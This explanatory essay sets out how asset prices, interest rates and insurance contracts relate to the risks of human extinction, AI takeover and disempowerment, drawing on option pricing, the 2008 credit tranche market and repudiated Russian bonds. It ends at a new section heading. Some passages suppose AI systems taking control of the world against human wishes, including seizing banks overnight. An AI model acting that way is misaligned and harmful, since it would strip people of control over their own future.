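# Why financial markets cannot price human extinction or AI takeover

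## What a price says about the future

In financial markets, people trade claims on future payments. A government bond is a claim on a fixed sum at a fixed date, and a share is a claim on part of whatever a company earns. What buyers will pay for a claim depends on what they think will happen, so economists and central banks use prices to learn what investors expect. For several years, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published estimates based on option prices, such as the chance that the euro would lose 20% of its dollar value within six months. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something later at a price agreed today.

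Some economists now apply similar reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI). Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates would rise a great deal if investors expected AI either to make the world vastly richer or to kill everyone. The usual objection is that nobody can collect on a bet that pays only after humanity is gone, so we may learn little about the danger from calm markets.

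### An asset as a list of payments

A state of the world is one complete way the future could turn out. The finance economist William Sharpe assumes in *Equilibrium Simulation* that several states are possible, exactly one will happen, and each has a probability. An asset can then be described by what it pays in each state.

Suppose next year has two possible states, normal and bad, and everybody thinks them equally likely. The numbers here come from *Risk Premia*, a teaching text on a Stanford University website that uses good and bad weather as the two states.

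| | Price today | Payment in a normal year | Payment in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | $1.00 | $1.05 | $1.05 |
| Share | $1.00 | $1.26 | $0.96 |

An investor can combine these two assets into a third that pays only in a bad year. She buys four bonds for $4.00, then borrows three and a third shares and sells them for $3.33, so the package costs her 67 cents. Next year she owes whatever those shares pay. In a normal year, her bonds pay $4.20 and she owes $4.20, so she ends with nothing. In a bad year, the bonds still pay $4.20 but she owes only $3.20, so she keeps a dollar. She can use the same method to build an asset that pays a dollar only in a normal year, which costs 29 cents.

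Both dollars have the same chance of arriving, yet the one that arrives in a bad year costs more than twice as much as the other. *Risk Premia* attributes this to scarcity, since the society produces less in a bad year and people value an extra dollar more. Economists measure this with marginal utility, which is how much one more unit of consumption is worth to a person. "The last bite is never as satisfying as the first," Cochrane writes in the textbook chapter *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, so marginal utility is higher when a person is poor than when she is rich.

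Cochrane derives the general formula from a choice that every saver faces. Buying a little more of an asset costs the saver its price, times the marginal utility of what she could have consumed today instead. It brings her the asset's payment next year, times her marginal utility in whichever state has then come about. She keeps buying as long as the expected gain exceeds the loss and stops when the two are equal. Solving for the price at that stopping point gives

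price = sum over all states of (probability × stochastic discount factor × payment)

or, in Cochrane's shorthand, p = E(mx). Here x is the payment, E is the average over states according to their probabilities, and m is the stochastic discount factor, the weight that investors put today on a payment in a given future state. ("Stochastic" means only that the weight differs from state to state.) The weight has two ingredients:

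m = β × (marginal utility in that state) ÷ (marginal utility today)

The number β, usually a little below one, represents time preference, or how much less people value consumption simply because it comes later.

In the example, each state's weight is the price of a dollar paid only in that state, divided by the chance of that state. This gives 0.57 for the normal year and 1.33 for the bad one. With these weights, the normal year contributes 0.5 × 0.57 × 1.26, or 36 cents, to the share's price and the bad year contributes 0.5 × 1.33 × 0.96, or 64 cents. These add up to the correct price of one dollar, with most of the value coming from the year in which the share does badly.

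Sharpe calls the weight "price per chance" and computes it for a toy economy in which two people, Mario and Hue, trade claims that pay in fish. There are four possible states, two with 80 fish and two with 120, and their probabilities range from 15% to 35%. After trading, the weight is 1.41 in both 80-fish states and 0.66 in both 120-fish states. It depends on how many fish there are in a state, not on how likely the state is.

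### Why a price is not a probability

Someone who saw only the prices of the bond and the share could work out that a bad-year dollar costs 67 cents, but not that people give the bad year a 50% chance, because quite different beliefs lead to the same prices.

| Chance people give a bad year | Weight on a normal year | Weight on a bad year | Price of a normal-year dollar | Price of a bad-year dollar |
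|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.57 | 1.33 | $0.29 | $0.67 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.95 | $0.29 | $0.67 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 3.33 | $0.29 | $0.67 |

People in the middle row think a bad year is likely and value a dollar equally in either year. People in the bottom row think a bad year is unlikely but value a dollar more in a bad year than in a good one. The bond and the share each cost $1.00 in every row, and any other contract on these two states would also have the same price in every row.

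The probabilities that central banks derive from option prices contain the same mixture, and economists call them market-based or "risk-neutral" probabilities. In the example, the market-based probability of a bad year is 70% (the 67 cents plus a year's interest) even when everyone believes the probability is 50%. In *Market-Based Probabilities*, the Minneapolis bank's explanation of its estimates, Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues consider the mixture an advantage, because a policymaker who compares costs now with benefits later ought to care how valuable resources will be when the benefits arrive. Someone who only wants to know how likely a disaster is needs an estimate of the weight from another source.

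Such estimates usually start from the risk premium, the difference between an asset's expected return and the return on a riskless one. The share pays $1.11 on average, an 11% return against the bond's 5%, so its risk premium is six percentage points. Investors demand that premium because the share pays least when they most need money, not because of uncertainty as such. The package that pays a dollar in a bad year and nothing otherwise is riskier than the share on its own, yet its expected return is minus 25%. People hold it for the same reason they buy fire insurance, which Cochrane uses as his extreme case. Insurance costs more than it pays out on average, but it pays when the house has burned down.

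Economists have struggled to infer these weights from observed premiums, even for ordinary risks. The usual model sets marginal utility at consumption c equal to c to the power −γ, where a larger γ means that an extra dollar gains value faster as people get poorer. With γ at 2, halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to her. Cochrane reports that over fifty years US shares returned about 9% a year after inflation and Treasury bills (short-term government debt) about 1%, while consumption growth varied by only about one percentage point. To fit those figures, the model needs a γ of 50, which would mean that a 1% fall in consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 65% more. That is hard to believe of anyone. Cochrane offers three explanations: people may be far more risk-averse than economists had thought, the returns may have been largely luck, or something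 may be deeply wrong with the model. If the weight is this hard to estimate for recessions, on which there are decades of data, any estimate of it for an unprecedented catastrophe deserves suspicion. Extinction is the exception, because the weight is zero when nobody is left to spend the money.

### Interest rates and hazard rates

A riskless bond pays the same in every state, so its price depends only on the average weight. In the example that average is 0.95, so a bond paying $1.05 costs about a dollar. For this reason, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses US government bonds to infer investors' beliefs about AI. A bond's payments are fixed, but a share price can move because the weights have changed or because people expect different profits, and it is hard to tell which.

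The interest rate that matters here is the real interest rate, the rate after subtracting expected inflation. It measures how much extra consumption a saver gets later for what she gives up now. Since nobody can observe expected inflation directly, Chow and colleagues rely partly on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. If consumption growth follows the usual bell curve (in logarithms), Cochrane's formula reduces to

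r = δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

where r is the real interest rate, δ is time preference as a yearly rate, g is the expected growth of consumption and σ is the standard deviation of that growth, a measure of how uncertain it is. For illustration, take a time preference of 1% a year, growth of 2%, a γ of 2 and a σ of 1%. The formula then gives 1% plus 4% minus a negligible 0.02%, so about 5%. Growth does most of the work, because people who expect to be richer see less reason to save, and borrowers have to offer them a higher rate before they will lend. Greater uncertainty pulls the other way, since worried people put money aside. Cochrane adds a caution about cause and effect. The same equation can describe expected growth setting the interest rate, or the interest rate leading people to postpone consumption and so setting its growth.

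Catastrophes seldom have a known date, so the natural measure of their risk is a hazard rate, the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Overcoming Bias' *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes an example from the economists Pindyck and Wang, who inferred from US market and economic data a hazard rate of 0.017, or 1.7% a year, for a shock that destroys at least 15% of the country's capital. A yearly risk of this size grows large over the life of a long bond. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one such shock is 1 − e^(−0.017 × 50), or 57%. Multiplying 1.7% by fifty gives 85%, which is too high because it counts repeat shocks.

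### Why traders' knowledge reaches the price

So far, the probabilities in the formula have been whatever investors believe. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, prices reflect what informed traders know about future payments, because those traders can profit from their knowledge. A trader who knows that a share is too cheap buys it, and such buying raises the price until the share is no longer too cheap.

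Eugene Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970) defines an efficient market, in the standard wording, as one whose prices "fully reflect" all available information. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, attribute efficiency to competition, fairly free entry and cheap information. Fama's second paper called *Efficient Capital Markets* (1991) says that the strong form of the claim requires gathering information and trading on it to cost nothing, which is never quite true. *Risk Premia* remarks that identical goods tend towards one price but that there is no "law of one probability", so a market can settle on a price while its traders disagree about the odds.

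Hanson argues that anyone who thinks markets underrate huge disasters should expect to profit from options that pay off mainly in such disasters, so he asks, why "aren't you buying?" That is a fair question about a crash or a war after which the seller of the option can still pay and the buyer can still spend the money. It is much less clear how the question applies to the outcomes that worry people about AI.

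### Extinction, takeover, disempowerment and explosive growth

Extinction is the death of all humans, after which no investor can use any payment. AI takeover means that AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. Disempowerment means that humans survive but lose control over their future, whether or not they keep their property. A takeover can end in extinction or disempowerment, and the difference matters greatly to an investor. A disempowered person might live comfortably on dividends from machine-run companies, or might hold shares that no court will enforce.

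Explosive growth is growth in world output of about 30% a year or more. At that rate output doubles in under three years, compared with more than twenty-three years at 3%. Chow and colleagues use this threshold to define "aligned" transformative AI, which does what people want and changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They define "unaligned" AI as AI that causes human extinction, which excludes takeovers that leave survivors.

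Surveys also often combine extinction with outcomes that some people would survive. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or to a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Comparing that 10% with a market price requires knowing how much of it is for extinction, because the survivors of a disempowerment may still have some use for money.

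Hanson and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish start from nearly the same theory but reach different conclusions about extinction. Hanson writes that speculative markets would not price in the risk, since extinction destroys all the assets and all the investors. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an earlier version of their argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the market was badly wrong. Silicon Valley's growth expectations were still not visible in interest rates in March 2026, when a Mercatus Center podcast interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), discussed why. The efficient-market claim relies on traders profiting from being right, so if no one can profit from correctly predicting extinction, it is unclear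 what calm prices show.

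## Why a claim that pays only after extinction is worth nothing

Imagine a contract that pays a million dollars on the day after the last human dies. Nobody would give a cent for it, even if they were certain that the day was coming. Some people conclude that we can learn nothing about extinction from markets. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. A payment is worth only what its holder can do with it.
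2. After extinction there are no holders.
3. So a claim that pays only after extinction is worth nothing, however likely extinction is.
4. So a trader who sees the danger earns nothing by buying such claims.
5. So prices carry no trace of the danger.

Hanson treats the conclusion as obvious, and puts an "of course" in front of it in his Overcoming Bias post. In another post, *Refuge Markets*, he wrote that "no one is left afterward to collect on bets." (He was proposing a market in places in a disaster shelter, which would hold their value until much nearer the end.)

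Steps 1 to 4 are sound, but step 5 does not follow from them.

### Why nobody would buy the contract

People buy life insurance, which pays after their own deaths, because somebody they care about will still be there to spend the money. Growiec and Prettner (2025) model this motive in *The Paradox of Doom*. In their model, each person has a chance m of dying individually in any year, humanity has a chance M of going extinct, and there is no other reason for impatience. Someone who cares only about herself gives consumption t years away a weight of (1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t, so both risks reduce its value to her in the same way. Someone who cares just as much about her descendants, in a family whose births exactly replace its deaths, uses a weight of (1 − M)^t, because her descendants can still consume after she dies but nobody can after extinction.

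Andrews and Farboodi explicitly assume that human investors place no value on what assets would pay after human extinction. An investor who cared about something other than humans, and wanted her fortune to go to the machines that outlived her, would be an exception, but there cannot be many such people.

The argument applies only to money that arrives when nobody is alive. A disaster may take years to kill everyone. The blog post *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* gives the example of a nuclear winter that sets off one failure after another. A contract that pays when a nuclear war breaks out still leaves its holder some time to spend the money.

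Money paid only after extinction is worth zero under the pricing formula, however likely extinction is. If extinction is 99% likely, the million-dollar contract is worth 0.99 × 0 × $1,000,000 = $0. Finance theorists normally rule out a weight of zero, because it would let someone get a chance of a payment for free. Andrews and Farboodi relax the rule for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the payment. Extreme abundance could also make the weight zero, since an extra dollar is useless to people who already have everything they want. *Bets on an Extreme Future*, a blog post about a wager on how people would first build human-level AI, lists extreme utopias and dystopias, along with extinction, among the conditions that make a bet hard to settle.

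### Why other prices still fall

Step 5 wrongly generalizes from one contract to all contracts. An ordinary asset pays only if somebody is there to receive the payment, so its buyer is betting that humanity will survive. If survival becomes less likely, the asset should be worth less.

The bond and the share from the earlier example show this. Suppose that people now see a 2% chance of extinction next year, a 49% chance of a normal year and a 49% chance of a bad year. Suppose too that their spending today and the spending they expect if they survive are the same as before, so the weights on the two surviving states do not change.

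| | Price with no extinction risk | Price with a 2% extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bond | $1.00 | $0.98 |
| Share | $1.00 | $0.98 |
| A dollar paid only in a normal year | 28.6 cents | 28.0 cents |
| A dollar paid only in a bad year | 66.7 cents | 65.3 cents |
| A dollar paid only after extinction | | 0 cents |

The contract on extinction is worthless, as the argument predicts, yet the danger has taken 2% off everything else.

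The loss is larger for payments further away. Let h be the hazard rate of extinction, and assume for now that it is the same every year. Divide the next T years into n short intervals. Humanity gets through each interval with a chance of about 1 − hT/n, so it gets through all of them with a chance of (1 − hT/n)^n. As the intervals become shorter, this approaches e^(−hT). The price of a payment due in T years then has two parts:

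price = (chance of survival × average of weight × payment if humanity survives) + (chance of extinction × 0)

The second part vanishes, which leaves

price = e^(−hT) × price without the hazard

Growiec and Prettner's (1 − M)^t is the same factor, with time counted in whole years. The table shows what share of its value a payment keeps.

| Hazard rate | Due in 1 year | Due in 10 years | Due in 30 years | Due in 50 years |
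|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 0.5% a year | 99.5% | 95% | 86% | 78% |
| 2% a year | 98% | 82% | 55% | 37% |

At a discount rate of 2% a year, a claim due in thirty years is worth 45% less than its face value today. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within thirty years, a hazard rate of about 0.35% a year, should pay 10% less for it.

A bond that sells for less gives its buyer a higher return, so the hazard rate adds directly to the interest rate. The formula for the real interest rate becomes

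r = δ + h + γg − ½γ²σ²

and the 5% in the earlier illustration becomes 7% with a hazard rate of 2%. The person who sees a 10% chance over thirty years would want an extra 0.35 percentage points. That is a real trace but a faint one, since long-term interest rates often move by that much for reasons that have nothing to do with the end of the world.

Lenders use similar arithmetic for borrowers who may go bankrupt. *Non-Linear Discounting and Default Compensation* (2020) compares adding the extinction rate to the discount rate with a quirk of bank accounting, in which a bank that becomes more likely to default becomes more valuable on paper because its debts are worth less. The paper objects to adding the extinction rate because real defaults are partial, and the surviving parties have to cover what the others owed. That objection is fair when a disaster leaves survivors, but it doesn't apply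 to extinction.

### What happens to shares

A share has no final date, so its price adds up dividends from next year to the distant future. If investors discount dividends at a rate ρ and expect them to grow at a rate g, the share is worth 1 ÷ (ρ − g) times its yearly dividend. With a gap of 4% between the two rates, that is 25 times. A hazard rate of 2% widens the gap to 6%, and the share falls to about 17 times its dividend. For a $100 share that pays $4 a year, the loss breaks down like this:

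| Dividends due | Value without the hazard | Value with a 2% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| In the first 10 years | $33 | $30 |
| In years 10 to 30 | $37 | $26 |
| After year 30 | $30 | $11 |
| All dividends | $100 | $67 |

Nearly all of the loss comes from dividends more than ten years away. An investor who buys at $67 and survives the following years earns two percentage points a year more than she would have earned at $100, which compensates her for the risk she took.

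An investor who fears extinction gets the same extra return on bonds as on shares, so the gap between the two returns stays the same. *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro 2006) shows this pattern. Its model is about wars and depressions that people survive, but extinction risk works like time preference, which the paper varies. When time preference rises from 2% to 3% a year, the expected return on shares rises from 6.1% to 7.1% and the return on short-term government debt from 2.5% to 3.5%. The ratio of share prices to earnings falls from 24.4 to 19.6, but the gap between the two returns stays at 3.6 percentage points. Economists often look to that gap, the risk premium on shares, for signs that investors fear a disaster, but a pure extinction risk would not change it.

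### Payments due on the same date

Andrews and Farboodi prove a more general version of this. Take any two assets that each make a single payment, both on the same date. The price of each is the chance that the stochastic discount factor is above zero, times the average of weight × payment in the states where it is above zero. Dividing one price by the other cancels the chance:

price of A ÷ price of B = (average of weight × A's payment, if the weight is above zero) ÷ (average of weight × B's payment, if the weight is above zero)

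The ratio depends only on what investors believe about the states in which money is still useful, however likely they think extinction is. In the example with the 2% risk, the bond and the share both fell to 98 cents, so their ratio stayed at one.

The market-based probabilities that central banks take from option prices are ratios of this kind. In the example, the market-based probability of a bad year was 70% before anyone worried about extinction. With the 2% risk, a dollar paid only in a bad year costs 65.3 cents and a dollar paid in either kind of year costs 93.3 cents, so the probability is still 70% (65.3 ÷ 93.3). The probabilities of the surviving states still add up to 100%, so an economist who had only these probabilities would see no sign of the extinction risk.

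The result also implies that if the ratio of two same-date prices moves, something other than the chance of extinction must have changed. Andrews and Farboodi use this to help interpret the movements of bond yields around AI model releases. But an unchanged ratio is compatible with any change in the chance of extinction. News about AI is also likely to change several beliefs at once. Someone who learns that AI is more dangerous than she thought may also change her mind about how rich the survivors would be, which would affect the ratio.

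Hanson tries to reach extinction by another route, through the disasters next to it. He asks how likely extinction can be if there is almost no chance of an event that destroys 95% of capital. Pindyck and Wang's model has a formula for such events. Over T years, the chance of at least one shock that destroys more than a fraction L of capital is

1 − e^(−λT(1 − L)^α)

where λ is the number of shocks a year and α sets how quickly large shocks become rare. They estimate λ at 0.734 and α at 23.17, so that a shock comes about every 1.4 years and destroys 4% of capital on average. Hanson applies the formula to two centuries and gets a chance of 1.6 in 100,000 that a shock destroys more than half of capital. He then tries an α of 6.27, which other economists estimated from historical falls in consumption. The chance of losing half rises to 85%, while the chance of losing 95% is still only one in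 a million.

The formula's answer moves from 1.6 in 100,000 to 85% when one parameter changes, so it is not a firm basis for judging anything larger. Hanson adds that very large disasters may follow a different distribution from small ones, which the formula would miss. The formula also estimates only the chances of losing capital, so it has little bearing on some ways everyone could die. A pathogen could kill everyone without destroying a single factory, and an AI system that meant to kill everyone would not have to destroy 95% of capital first.

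### Near and distant payments

Ratios of same-date prices don't reveal extinction risk, so any evidence of it must come from the level of prices and the difference between the prices of near and distant payments. At a steady hazard rate of 2% a year, a ten-year claim keeps 82% of its value and a fifty-year claim 37%, so the distant claim becomes much cheaper relative to the near one.

If the danger is concentrated in particular years, the pattern in bond prices is more distinctive. Suppose investors expect a hazard rate of 2% a year between ten and twenty years from now, perhaps because they expect powerful AI to arrive then, and no danger before or after. A five-year bond keeps its full value, while thirty-year and fifty-year bonds each lose 18% because both are exposed to the same ten years of danger. Comparing bonds of different lengths gives the interest rate for lending between any two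 future dates, and this rate would be two percentage points higher for those ten years and unchanged for all others.

Other expectations also raise interest rates. Apart from the small term for uncertainty, the rate depends only on the sum δ + h + γg. With γ at 2, an extinction hazard of 2% a year raises it as much as one extra point of yearly growth. Good and bad outcomes from AI therefore both push interest rates up, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *AGI and the EMH*. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, the arrival of a post-scarcity society has the same effect on prices as extinction, because asset holdings stop mattering in both cases. Extinction risk does affect the level of prices, but a rise in interest rates would not by itself show that investors feared extinction.

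### Why being right earns nothing

All of this assumes that investors believe in the danger. For ordinary risks, we can expect their beliefs to be roughly right, because traders who judge a risk well make money and can then influence the price more. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* treats the failure of this process for extinction risks as a worse problem than the difficulty of collecting on a bet. Traders who greatly overestimate the danger and bet on it gradually lose their money, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens.

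Even an investor who estimates the danger correctly falls behind. Suppose two investors, Ana and Ben, start equally rich, are equally impatient and trade freely on their disagreements. Because both have a γ of 1, each divides their savings among possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign. Each year, Ana's wealth relative to Ben's is multiplied by the probability she gave to what happened, divided by the probability he gave it.

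Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about stock market crashes. Ana thinks there is a 2% chance of one each year, Ben thinks 1%, and Ana is right. Over a century there are two crashes, as she expected. Each crash doubles her wealth relative to Ben's, and each of the 98 quiet years reduces it by about 1%. She ends up with 2 × 2 × (0.98 ÷ 0.99)^98, or about 1.5 times as much money as Ben.

Now suppose Ana and Ben have the same disagreement about extinction, with Ana putting the annual chance at 2% and Ben at 1%. Ana cannot bet 2% of her savings on an outcome in which money is useless, so she spends that part each year instead. If humanity survives the century, she has received no payout for being right in any year, and she has (0.98 ÷ 0.99)^100, or 36%, of what Ben has, whatever the true danger was. If her 2% was correct, there was an 87% chance that humanity would go extinct before the century ended.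 She could have kept level with Ben by ignoring her belief when she saved and invested, but then her belief would not have affected prices.

The effect on prices is slow. In this model, the hazard rate built into bond prices is the average of investors' beliefs, weighted by how much each investor spends. If people like Ana start out doing half of all spending, the average is 1.5%. After a century of survival, they do 27% of it and the average is about 1.3%, though nobody has changed their mind. Real investors do not trade on their beliefs this neatly, and few would hold a view for a century. The more serious difference from ordinary markets is that a small group who were right about extinction could not profit enough from it to move prices, whereas someone who starts with little money and correctly foresees a run of crashes can.

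## Prices as forecasts that assume contracts will still be honoured

After extinction, a payment is worth nothing because nobody is left to spend it. Many other disasters would leave plenty of survivors who need money, but the contracts they bought as protection might not pay out. The seller might be bankrupt, the exchange closed or the currency worthless, or there might be no court to enforce the debt. An AI takeover could have the same effect without killing anyone. Buyers who expect a contract to fail in most disasters will not pay much for it, so its price understates the danger.

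### What the price measures

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster next year. A contract promises a dollar if the disaster happens, but sellers honour their contracts in only one disaster in five. They always honour them in a year without a disaster. Suppose also that interest is zero and, for now, that a dollar is equally useful in every outcome.

The contract pays in a fifth of the 10%, so it is worth 2 cents. A second contract from the same seller promises a dollar whatever happens. It pays in the 90% of cases without a disaster and in the same 2% with one, so it is worth 92 cents. As with the options in the earlier sections, the market-implied probability is the first price divided by the second, which is 2 ÷ 92, or 2.2%. In general,

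market-implied probability = (chance that the event happens and the contract settles) ÷ (chance that the contract settles)

The price is a conditional forecast, the chance of the disaster given that the contract can be settled. If the disaster has probability p, and sellers honour their contracts in every normal year and in a fraction s of disasters, this forecast is ps ÷ (ps + 1 − p).

| Share of disasters in which sellers pay | Market-implied probability if the true chance is 10% | Market-implied probability if the true chance is 50% |
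|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 50% |
| One in two | 5.3% | 33% |
| One in five | 2.2% | 17% |
| One in twenty | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

Someone who knew s could recover the true probability from the price. An implied probability of 2.2% means odds of 1 to 45. If s is one in five, multiplying those odds by five gives 1 to 9, which is the original 10%. But the price does not reveal s. The same 2.2% would appear if the danger were 2.2% and sellers always paid, or if it were 31% and sellers paid one time in twenty.

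Andrews and Farboodi derived a ratio of the same form, but theirs leaves out the states in which money has no use. When sellers fail, money is still useful and only their promises lose value. Land, food or a sound foreign currency might even become more valuable, so prices in one market can reflect the risk of disaster while prices in another do not.

The result also depends on the assumption that a dollar is equally useful in every state. If a dollar were five times as useful after a disaster, the first contract would cost 10 cents and the second a dollar. The market-implied probability would then be 10%, which is correct only because two errors happen to cancel.

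### Who pays after a collapse?

One way investors can protect themselves against the failure of the whole financial system is to buy a put option on a share index, which gives them the right to sell the index at a fixed price. If that price is well below today's level, the put is called far out of the money, and it pays only after a crash. On an exchange, a clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and collects deposits from the sellers. With longer contracts, payment usually depends on a single bank. In *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) used Citigroup's quotes for five-year options on the S&P 500 index of US shares, because no exchange listed S&P 500 options that ran beyond three years. In November 2008, when US shares had fallen by about half from their peak, Citigroup needed a government rescue.

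Insurance against a US government default has a similar problem. In a credit default swap, the buyer pays a yearly premium and the seller covers the loss if a borrower defaults. The premium is roughly the yearly chance of default times the fraction of the debt that lenders would lose. If they would lose 40%, a premium of 0.4% a year implies a 1% yearly chance of default, provided the seller can pay. The sellers are mostly large banks, which own US government bonds themselves and depend on the government in a crisis. These contracts usually pay out in euros because a default might also damage the dollar. The premium is therefore most useful for estimating the chance of a mild default, such as a payment that arrives a few days late because Congress is arguing over the debt limit. It is much less useful for estimating the chance of a default that would also make the banks fail.

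### The safest slices of corporate debt

The best evidence comes from the market for insurance on pools of corporate debt around the 2008 financial crisis. Banks divided the losses on a pool into slices, called tranches. In an index of 125 large North American companies, the first tranche absorbed losses up to 3% of the pool, the next absorbed losses from 3% to 7%, and so on. The last, the super-senior tranche, lost money only if the pool's losses exceeded 30%. If creditors recovered 20% of what the failed companies owed, about 40% of the companies would have to default for losses to reach that level.

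Coval and colleagues call such investments economic catastrophe bonds because they fail only when the economy is in terrible shape. Investors should therefore demand a high return for holding them. The paper calculates this return in three steps.

1. Option prices reveal what a dollar costs today if it will be paid only when the share index is at a given level in five years. For example, someone who buys the right to purchase the index at 90 and again at 110, and sells two rights to purchase it at 100, has a package that pays only if the index ends between 90 and 110.
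2. A model gives the number of companies that would default at each level of the index. Coval and colleagues adjust it until it reproduces the actual cost of insuring the whole pool.
3. The tranche's contract says what it loses in each case, and the prices from the first step put a value on those losses.

Between September 2004 and September 2007, the calculated premium was more than three times the actual premium for the 7–10% tranche and about four times for the 10–15% tranche. According to Coval and colleagues, an investor could have earned four to five times as much for similar risk by selling put options. They suggest that investors relied on credit ratings, which measure how likely a default is but not how bad the economy will be when it happens.

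Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang (2010), in *On the Relative Pricing of Long Maturity S&P 500 Index Options*, dispute the finding that insurance against a corporate collapse was far too cheap. The earlier model matched only the five-year cost of insuring the pool of 125 companies, and it assumed that any defaults came at the end of the five years. Matching the cost over shorter periods as well brings some defaults forward and attributes more of them to trouble at individual companies. Such troubles largely average out across the pool, so its losses seldom reach the senior tranches. The calculated premiums then fit the actual ones, both before and during the crisis.

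The same paper found that the puts people trade do not cover falls deep enough to show how likely a catastrophic crash is. Different assumptions about such a crash produce almost the same prices for these options but very different prices for the super-senior tranche. The paper therefore has to estimate the catastrophe risk from the price of that tranche, and cannot use options to check whether the price is right.

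Both sides treat the insurance as if the seller would always pay, but the insurance company AIG, a large seller of protection on the safest tranches of debt pools, survived September 2008 only because the Federal Reserve lent it money. Doubts about sellers like AIG would have lowered what buyers were willing to pay. Those doubts probably don't explain the gap that Coval and colleagues found, since the five-year options in the comparison also depended on a bank being able to pay. Sellers of default insurance often have to hand over collateral when the insurance gains value, which protects buyers if the trouble builds slowly.

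The prices were tiny. Seo and Wachter (2016), in *Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?*, report that insuring the 15–30% tranche cost an average of 0.06% a year before the crisis, or $6,000 a year for $10 million of cover. During the crisis, up to September 2008, it cost 0.69%. The premium on the super-senior tranche rose from almost nothing to 0.30%.

If a collapse would wipe out the whole tranche and sellers were certain to pay, a premium of 0.30% a year implies a chance of collapse of about 1.5% over five years. If sellers would have paid in only one such collapse in five, the same premium implies a chance of about 7%, nearly five times as high. The one-in-five figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many sellers would have survived.

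### When the exchanges closed and Russia stopped paying

Sometimes trading stops. The London and New York stock exchanges both closed on 31 July 1914, as the First World War was beginning. New York resumed trading in shares in December, and London reopened in January 1915. Until then, investors who had correctly predicted the war could not use the exchanges to sell their shares, and an option that expired that autumn would have had no official price to settle against.

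Revolutions can do lasting damage to the institutions that honour contracts. If somebody in St Petersburg had foreseen the Russian Revolution in 1913 and bought insurance against it from a local bank, she would have received nothing, because the Bolsheviks nationalized the banks in December 1917.

Foreign holders of Russian government bonds fared differently, at least at first. On 8 February 1918, the Soviet government repudiated all Tsarist debts. *Why Do Investors Still Hope?* (Oosterlinck, 2004) tracks the Paris price of a fifty-year bond from 1906. The bond still traded at 55% of face value the day after the repudiation. It never fell below 45% before the end of 1919, and it reached 62.5% in October 1919.

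The issuer had said it would never pay, so these prices make sense only if investors thought somebody else might. Oosterlinck identifies three candidates:

- A new Russian government might defeat the Bolsheviks and honour the debt.
- New countries such as Poland and the Baltic states were responsible for part of it under international law.
- The French government had helped to sell the bonds to its citizens, and it had set a precedent by reimbursing about half of what French investors lost on repudiated Mexican debt in the 1860s.

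The price depended on the chance of these rescues, which differed from place to place. France signalled that it might compensate bondholders, while Britain considered this only briefly. Wartime controls prevented traders from buying in one city and selling in the other, so prices in Paris and London diverged even though the Russian promise was the same.

Oosterlinck and Landon-Lane (2006) conclude in *Hope Springs Eternal* that Russian bond prices essentially reflected extreme events that investors expected but that never happened. The bond had kept its value because investors thought the revolution might fail or a foreign government might step in. An observer in 1918 would have been badly wrong to take the price of 55% as a sign that the revolution had done little damage to Russia's credit.

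Even these quoted prices may be unreliable. In December 1917, a French financial newspaper described the market for Russian bonds as non-existent because sellers could not find buyers. Oosterlinck found further periods of very little trading in 1918 and 1919, and the records do not show how many bonds were sold at each price.

### Crises that hurt prices before contracts fail

A price that assumes contracts will be honoured is most misleading when everything fails at once. Many crises instead build over months, and traders can profit while banks and exchanges still work. For example, the cost of insuring against catastrophe through the tranches rose more than a hundredfold between 2005 and September 2008, although the insurance on the senior tranches never paid out. Seo and Wachter note that very few companies in the index ever defaulted.

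Suppose an investor bought five years of cover on $10 million of the 15–30% tranche at the pre-crisis premium of 0.06% a year. After two years she had paid $12,000. If the crisis had begun by then, new cover for the remaining three years cost about 0.48% a year, so her contract saved its holder $42,000 a year. Ignoring interest, she could sell it for up to $126,000. She could profit even if the collapse never happened, provided other investors became frightened while her counterparty was still solvent.

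Being able to resell a contract on the disaster itself does not remove the problem, however. In the first example, sellers honour one contract in five, so even on the eve of a certain disaster, a well-informed buyer would pay only 20 cents for a promise of a dollar. The price a year earlier already reflects this.

A contract that settles before the breakdown gives a stronger signal of disaster. Suppose that seven in ten disasters begin with a fall in share prices while banks are still sound. An option that pays a dollar after such a fall is worth at least 7 cents, compared with 2 cents for the contract on the disaster. But the option's price also reflects the chance of a crash that leads to nothing worse than a recession, so the signal is much less specific.

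This works only if there is a warning. If an AI system seized control of the banks overnight, such an option would have no time to pay, so traders who expected a sudden takeover would have little reason to buy one. The opportunity can also disappear during a slower crisis. According to Seo and Wachter, tranches of the index versions introduced after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 traded too rarely for their prices to mean much.

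## Severe disasters with survivors, and why they move prices the other way

The risk of a deep depression or a lost war raises the price of a safe bond and lowers interest rates, because buyers expect to survive the disaster poor and in need of the money. Under the same pricing formula, extinction risk has the opposite effect, because buyers may not live to collect.

### How a rare collapse lowers the safe rate

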